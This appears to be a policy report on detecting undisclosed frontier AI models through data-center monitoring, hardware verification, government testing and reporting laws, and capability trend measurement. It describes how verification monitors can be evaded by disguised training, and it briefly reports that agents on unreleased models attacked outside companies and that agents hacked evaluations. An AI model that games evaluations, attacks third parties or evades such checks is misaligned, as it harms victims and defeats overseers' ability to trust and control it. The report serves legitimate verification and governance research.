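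The best argument for this kind of monitoring is that it can give notice before new capacity is ready. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers at large sites are hard to hide. A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an analyst who spots land clearing may have a year or more of warning, which the debris filters of 1949 could not give. If the next big advance needs a data center much larger than any of today's, satellites should reveal the site in time for governments to ask what it is for.

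If the advance comes from a better training method on chips that are already running, satellites will probably show nothing new. An alert would then have to come from someone who knows what the chips are doing. The White House claim about Kimi K3 included the model, the type of chip and the country where Moonshot had rented it. Some of this must have come from a source other than satellite images, probably a cloud company, a chip seller or a spy.

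## Measuring devices and checks inside AI data centers

Equipment inside a data center might show what its chips are calculating, which a satellite can't, if the operator agrees to have it there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both that the chips did the work the operator declared and that they did nothing else. Secrecy makes this difficult, because an inspector who could read a company's models, data and code could also steal them. The main proposals are ways to prove something about the work while revealing as little of it as possible.

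| Method | What it measures | What it can show | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | The electricity a chip draws | Roughly what kind of work the chip is doing | The model, data and code |
| Network tap | A fingerprint of all traffic in and out | Whether the operator's records match the traffic | The traffic, except samples that go to a secure facility |
| Signed chip statement | The software loaded on the chip | That this software, and no altered version, was running | The data it processed |
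| Re-running a sample | The results of selected computations | That declared work gives the declared results | The work, if both sides trust the place that re-runs it |
| AI inspector | Files the operator lets it open | The answer to an agreed question | Everything except the answer |

### Meters and network taps

To train a model, chips repeatedly run it on some data, calculate how its settings should change, and update the settings. Answering customers' questions takes only the first step. The second step needs about twice as much calculation as the first, and the third briefly changes the current a chip draws, so training leaves a recognizable pattern.

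Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms at once in a data center with 100,000 chips, none of them training. Inspectors could presumably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips together.

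These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method depends on hardware that prevents tampering. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program separated training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

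Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200 but trained the program only on permitted work, so that anything else would raise an alarm. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate estimated from one alarm is very uncertain. The model in the experiment was also more than a thousand times smaller than the largest models in use.

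All three studies included training disguised as something else. Detection rates usually stayed high but fell considerably for some disguises that the detection programs had not been trained to recognize. Kimpson's method was less affected, but it can fail without any sign of trouble if its recording of the permitted work is incomplete or falsified. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even an imperfect meter would make cheating slower.

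Power meters are better at identifying the kind of work a data center is doing than at measuring the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much computation an operator could hide, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap on every cable between a data center and the outside world. Each tap would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short number that serves as a fingerprint because nobody can practically make different data with the same hash. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later choose some and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. A splitter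 in the optical fiber would let the operator confirm that only hashes were going to the inspectors.

Nobody has built this device, but its designers think a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would detect the results of undeclared work only when they leave the data center, so it could miss an undisclosed model doing research inside, which might send out nothing suspicious for some time.

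### Chips that sign statements

Some chips can create an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner can't look into. When the enclave starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in it and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how participants can use this report to trust a result without taking each other's word for it. Each participant compares the fingerprint with software it has already inspected, and releases its data only if every part matches.

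The signature proves which software was running, but someone still has to read its code to find out whether it leaks data or gives false answers. Everyone must also trust the chip, which would be awkward in an agreement between the United States and China because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and warn that operators may need to replace chips that aren't secure enough. They still think built-in features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

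Some of the technology is already on sale. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests using protected hardware, called trusted execution environments (TEEs), to prove that every request to a model passes through safety filters and a log, without anyone reading users' chats. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that cloud companies offer little of this for AI models. Google and Amazon both rent out protected machines, yet neither offered that protection through its main service for running AI models. Adding a device to existing chips might be quicker than developing new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in less than two years.

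### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can also repeat some of the computations and compare the results with the operator's records. IFP likens this to tax audits, which deter cheating even though auditors don't check every receipt.

Suppose a share f of the records breaks the rules. One record chosen at random is honest with probability 1 − f, so n of them are all honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

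P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of records that break the rules | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 27% |

If a fraction f of a data center's records involve a violation, inspectors need to check about 3/f randomly chosen records for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. This number is about the same whether the data center keeps a million records or a trillion, which makes sampling practical at large sites. But a small share of a large site's computation can still be a lot. Colossus 2 could do roughly 7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and 0.1 percent of that is seven times the limit for a full training run in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. The treaty's limit for further training of an existing model, 10²³ operations, is only about 0.0014 percent of the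 90-day total. If each record covers the same amount of computation, catching a violation of that size with 95 percent probability would take around 210,000 checks.

The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which records inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) addresses this by having the operator commit to a record of each stretch of training before anyone draws the sample. The draw uses random numbers generated only after that commitment. The inspector then repeats the chosen stretches from their starting points and measures how much the results differ from the recorded ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies sampling to a model's answers and to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It points out that customers can check some parts more often than others without telling the company which.

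Re-running a model to check a company's work may not reproduce the output exactly, even if the company was honest, because chips can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same question on the same model gave 80 different answers. When they used the same random numbers in the original run and the repeat to pick each token (a word or piece of a word), more than 98 percent of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a company had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without re-running or revealing it, but one such system needed about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

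Sampling cannot detect work that the operator never recorded, so inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time and show that too little unaccounted time remains for a violation. To repeat secret computations, they would need a data center that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

### An AI inspector that gives short answers

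An AI model could check claims that meters and samples can't, such as whether a company's code does what the company says it does. It could read the code inside an enclave, give a short answer and then lose its memory. A human expert could also check the code, but would remember it afterward.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype that can answer questions only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a model. Rowstron tested it on the code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. When he gave the questioner the wrong paper, it reported a mismatch every time. With the right papers, it reported problems in a few cases, and he checked these and agreed. It also flagged that a draft of his own paper described a limit on questions that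 he had not yet programmed.

The prototype's answers were less consistent on matters of judgment. Three questions were about the quality of the code, so the choice of paper shouldn't have mattered much, but 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. The test was also easier than a real inspection because the owners weren't trying to fool anyone. Rowstron only simulated the enclave, and the AI model ran on an outside company's servers, so that company could see some of the code.

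A dishonest owner could try to mislead the inspector. Rowstron's system keeps a signed record of what the inspector read, which might expose the attempt later. IFP expects owners to keep finding new ways to deceive the inspector and inspectors to keep countering them, and would not rely on this method alone. The two sides also have to agree on what the inspector may look for. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a plan that both sign, so that neither can widen the search alone.

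If it worked, an inspector could help with the problem that satellites don't solve. A government could ask whether a company is using an undisclosed model, and the company would reveal almost nothing else by answering. But the answer would cover only the files the company let the inspector open.

### A field of about 50 people

According to IFP, none of these methods is mature, and barely 50 people worldwide work on them, even by some optimistic estimates. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers building such devices.

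A government that wanted to restrict training today would therefore have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a pause would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would let them reopen. IFP similarly argues for investing in better tools now, because without them "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

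IFP's plan centers on an AI Verification Consortium of companies, philanthropists and government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would help lead it. The consortium would give engineers access to hardware, which is hard to afford because one rack of advanced chips can cost over $3 million and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. It would offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as meters that resist tampering and faster zero-knowledge proofs. An earlier contest for such proofs paid out more than $4 million and produced average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

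In a larger contest, each team would run a small cluster under mock agreements and could win prizes by breaking the agreements undetected or by catching other teams breaking them. IFP also wants a complete verifiable data center built, to test whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost.

The contest may be the most useful part, because outsiders are usually better than a check's designers at finding its flaws. IFP concedes that the contest couldn't match what a major power's intelligence service would try, and that American involvement may make other governments trust the results less, but it thinks speed matters more than that trust.

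### The nuclear comparison

IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to follow the precedent of Project Vela, which IFP describes as an effort to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. Vela's research began four years before the treaty, which makes it a better precedent than IFP's description implies.

The seismic research of the same period is also a precedent for starting early, but the theory of muffled explosions gave opponents of a full test ban an argument. Research on AI verification will probably also reveal new ways to cheat, and a government that doesn't want an agreement could cite them.

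People have argued for years about how closely verifying AI treaties would resemble verifying nuclear arms control. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that both would probably have to cover governments and companies, protect secrets, withstand well-funded cheats and track equipment with civilian uses. An important difference, he found, was that states were less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they gave its dangers a lower priority. He thought this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

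Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that the nuclear comparison "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also consider traditional arms control a poor fit for very advanced AI. One alternative in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, argues that a wider look at arms control reveals both valuable and irrelevant parallels.

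Horowitz and Kahn's objection is stronger against copying nuclear institutions wholesale than against the narrower lesson that governments should study verification before they need it. Money and attention are limited, but a field of 50 people can't be taking much of either from work on hospital or banking rules.

The comparison is weaker for what the sensors detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A current probe takes a physical measurement, but it shows only that a chip is training something. Fission products in fresh debris show that somebody split atoms, whereas the same chips doing the same kind of arithmetic could be training a medical model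 or one that breaks into computers. Companies can also improve a model's abilities without training it, so even a perfect training detector could miss a capability jump.

AI development is also continuous, unlike a nuclear test, so a closer nuclear parallel might be the inspectors who regularly check a power plant's uranium records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a similar system in which companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. He argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

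A long training run gives inspectors more chances to detect it than an explosion that is over in a second. If each day's checks had an independent 5 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run, a 90-day run would escape detection only about 1 percent of the time. But a company could finish a short round of further training in two days, which would escape detection about 90 percent of the time.

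## Government testing of AI models and duties to report

Governments learn most of what they know about new AI models from the companies that build them. A company may submit a model for testing, file a report on its risks, or disclose that something has gone wrong. No federal law in the United States requires a company to announce that it has trained a new frontier model, so the federal government relies mainly on voluntary testing. California and the European Union already require some reports, and New York and Illinois will start requiring them in January 2027.

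### Access before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

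The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The 30-day window runs up to a model's planned release, so a model that nobody plans to release has no window. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. But it is unclear whether that involves any testing, according to *Under the Radar*, a mid-2026 analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration.

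The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that month that the framework covers only closed models, which their developers don't let others download. A covered model must be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but by then the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks.

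Industry figures worry that companies left out of the briefings won't take part because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

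### CAISI and its British counterpart

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing models before the order. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and on May 5, 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An announcement from its parent agency, NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the models' full abilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

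CAISI has therefore seen some undisclosed models. But companies choose which models to hand over and when, and NIST does not say how long after training CAISI received them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary access and has no regulatory powers, but its testing seems to have produced more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities, list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may understate CAISI's work, some of which is secret. *Transformer* also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, although NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists one of a Chinese model released on June 16. The page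 has that title because in September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Most proposals for the center predate the change and call it CAISI.

Tests can also miss what a model can do. In July AISI warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The smallest capability jump that testing can reliably detect therefore depends partly on the tester's computing budget.

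Even a good test matters only if someone with authority uses the result. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning that users could get around their safeguards, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which *Transformer* attributes to a struggle among senior officials and presidential advisers. By November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That could give CAISI more influence but make it less independent.

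### What the laws require

The United States briefly had a broader federal rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. The duty applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

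The main duties now come from states and the European Union:

| Law | Applies from | Compute threshold | What developers have to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
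| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 10²⁵ operations | Any model above the threshold within two weeks, and serious incidents "without undue delay" |

These thresholds are low for today's largest data centers. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 31 hours, according to the estimate based on its power supply.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. No other American law comes as close to requiring regular reports on undisclosed models. But the summaries cover risk assessments, not test scores, so a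 company could probably comply without revealing that it has a much more capable model.

New York's law uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits are too infrequent to reveal a new model, though they might show that a company's earlier reports were incomplete.

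The EU rule can require notice much earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. But the act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. A company that trained a model only for its own researchers could argue that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

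Several federal bills would go further, but none had passed by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, an ability to substantially speed up or automate AI research. Most reporting rules apply only after harm occurs or above a compute threshold, whereas this one would apply directly to a jump in capability.

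### From the end of training to release

Suppose a large American company with European customers trains a model from January 1 to March 31, 2027, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff start using the model on April 1. Trusted partners get it on June 1 and the public on July 1. The company sends its risk summaries to California at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Event | What a government could learn |
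|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Latest date for the EU notice | That a model above 10²⁵ operations is coming |
| April 1 | Staff start using the model | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| May 2 | The American 30-day window opens | The model's results on classified cyber tests, if the company takes part |
| June 1 | Partners get the model | Whatever is in the public report that California requires at deployment |
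| June 30 | Next summary goes to California | The company's own view of the risk from internal use |

CAISI or AISI could get the model at any time, but only if the company chose to share it. With mandatory reports alone, American authorities might not hear about the model until June 1, when staff would have been using it for two months. The European Commission would know in January that a large model was coming, but not how capable it was. The company wouldn't know that either until training was well under way. If the company instead improved an existing model by changing the software around it, probably none of these rules would produce a notice before release.

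The two-month gap in this example matches the America First Policy Institute's estimate that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. The gap varies a good deal. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, and had used it internally for some time before that. The institute thinks the gap is probably growing, because companies now give new models to selected partners before the public.

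The June export controls show how a rule can miss an undisclosed model. The Commerce Department's letter reportedly named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could not use them. Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no such restriction.

A developer that has never released anything can be even harder to detect. The institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and says the government has no visibility into it. The state laws may not help much. A company with no product is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, so it could be exempt from California's duty to report on internal use even if it had trained a very capable model. California would still require it to report a critical safety incident if its model passed the compute threshold.

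### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IFP concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) likewise reported that state laws don't cover the incident.

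For California, the definition of a critical safety incident largely explains why. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator might argue that the July incident belongs in this category, but OpenAI would have had grounds to disagree. If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services but would not have had to tell the public.

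New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. Congress had passed no law on reporting such incidents, and the White House framework, finished a few weeks later, includes no process for reporting them publicly. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code under the act, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI could have argued that the act did not cover models it had not put on the market. The FRONTIER Act would have imposed the clearest duty to report. If the attack met its definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and say whether it involved internal use.

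The attack became public anyway, perhaps because it had victims outside OpenAI. A quieter failure inside one company might not.

### Ways to close the gap

The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any model that equals or beats their own best on the classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development. The government could ask for this under the voluntary framework or make it mandatory. Either way, it would learn of the model in the example by April 1, a month before the current window opens. But companies train models constantly, and many new ones will be slightly better than the last, so this threshold could produce more notices than a small government staff could examine. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce the number, but a company could then advance in steps too small to trigger a notice. The benchmarks also cover only cyber abilities for now, so they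 could miss a jump in biology.

The institute's less demanding option is a monthly report to the NSA, CAISI and other agencies, with benchmark scores and the amount of compute a company devotes to running undisclosed models. If a model appears at a random point in the reporting cycle, the average wait for the next report is half the cycle, or about 15 days for a monthly report and 45 for a quarterly one. In the example, which is close to the worst case, a report on April 30 would arrive two days before the current window opens. A monthly report would still cover models that the company never plans to release. However, the company would do its own measurements, and the government couldn't check the scores without access to the model.

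IFP proposes placing CAISI staff inside the companies. They could learn about major research projects and internal use that reporting forms don't cover, including a new training method before anyone has used it on a large model. But they would depend on the company's cooperation, and after a year in the same office they might adopt its views. Rotating staff between companies would reduce that risk but make companies more worried about their secrets.

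If a company deliberately hides a model, the government may need an employee to report it. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide federal protection. Under either, an employee who reported only that a very capable model existed might not be protected, because a company can lawfully have such a model and the model may have caused no harm.

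Monthly reports look like the best place to start, because they take little work and cover models that have no release date. They would work better if CAISI could ask for access to a model whose scores had risen sharply.

### Secrets, leaks and political misuse

Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants in the framework may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. IFP considers the concern manageable for general technical measures, which most leading companies already understand, but accepts that some breakthroughs are too sensitive to publish. A confidential report of benchmark scores reveals much less than access to the model would.

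Storing details of many companies' models on government systems also gives spies and hackers one more target. The America First Policy Institute answers that companies' own systems are already a target. If a foreign government steals a model that American agencies have never seen, it could have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. That is a good argument for telling the government about such models, but a weaker one for keeping copies of them in several agencies.

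The most serious objection is political misuse. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes Trump, warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model or hold back a competitor of a company he has invested in. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the export controls on Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a government request as voluntary. The center-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as de facto licensing. On June 25, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. The White House told CNBC that participation is voluntary and that it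 doesn't approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Most of these dangers come from the power to block a release or choose who gets a model, and a monitoring network doesn't need that power. A law could require companies to report to CAISI without giving the president any new power over releases. However, a president who knows about a company's best unreleased model can still put pressure on the company in other ways. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to address the risks by setting public rules, with judicial review of any attempt to restrict a model.

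David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that restricting access to the best models abandons the strategy for winning the AI race (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The delay to GPT-5.6 was short: it had a limited launch on June 26 and received permission for a broad one on July 8. Giving government testers earlier access could make such delays less likely, because companies already spend weeks preparing a model for the public and the testers could work during that time.

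### The cost of government capacity

CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. According to *Transformer*, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, or about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. That would bring CAISI roughly level with AISI, and $84 million is about what the United States spends each year on BioWatch. The America First Policy Institute has suggested a similar amount, $50 million to $100 million.

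The money would have to cover much more than release tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier companies, few enough that government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. Testing undisclosed models would add to the work, because a company may train several versions for each one it releases.

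Congress is considering much less. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allow the bill to authorize. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, but nobody had introduced it when *Transformer* described the negotiations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told *Transformer* that nothing might happen for a while, and then "some scary thing" could create sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. The Air Force similarly got the money for its full detection network after the first Soviet test.

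## Continuous measurement of AI capabilities by companies and independent evaluators

Companies and outside groups already give new models standard tasks, score the results and plot the scores over time. A jump in capability should appear as a bend in the trend. This repeated testing is the closest thing frontier AI has to an always-on sensor, although it produces a reading only when testers get a new model. A government that asked for monthly test scores would be building on this work.

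### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known trend. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly software work, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Some users care more about reliability, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that METR also plots an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter but has grown exponentially too. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, for example, the 80 percent horizon is 2 hours.

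METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every seven months. It suspected that progress had sped up in 2024 but had only six data points. By early 2026 it had enough newer models to estimate a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision. IFP was still using the seven-month figure in August.

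The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error matters less for detecting a change of pace, because if every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

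A bend in the time-horizon trend may not reflect a change in the pace of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a human. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models would seem to speed up as they passed through the easier range, even if they were improving steadily.

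The tests also become too easy as models improve. Once a model passes nearly every task, its time horizon is longer than the longest task, and METR has to extrapolate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

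Long tasks are harder to build and score. Somebody has to spend days on a task to time it, and METR has to estimate the time when nobody succeeds. METR also found that agents had hacked the evaluation in some apparently successful runs on long tasks (*Progress Report*, 2026). In the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

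### Epoch's capabilities index

Epoch AI, the group that maps data centers, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model behind it is similar to those used for school exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three from the benchmark scores. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark because other models' scores connect the benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

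The formula also shows why old benchmarks become less sensitive as models improve. A small gain in capability raises the score in proportion to s(1 − s), where s is the current score. That product is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and 0.048 at 95 percent, so a nearly solved benchmark is about a fifth as sensitive as it was at 50 percent. Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but only if someone keeps writing them.

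Epoch's data include 12 models released in July 2026. New record scores matter more for the trend at the frontier, and there were 13 between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning (Epoch AI).

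In the data of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90 percent range of 159.3 to 165.8. The range extends about three points in each direction, and three points is nearly three months of progress at the current pace.

### Anthropic's steeper trend

In August 2026, IFP described two measurements that seemed to conflict. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up.

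METR later got unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result: Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that without those models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed.

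Epoch measures the best public model from any company, and its September data contain no version of Mythos. Epoch could have detected a large change among the models it covers. If the highest public score had started rising twice as fast in early February, it would have been about 173 by late August. The old trend implied 165, and the actual score was 162.5.

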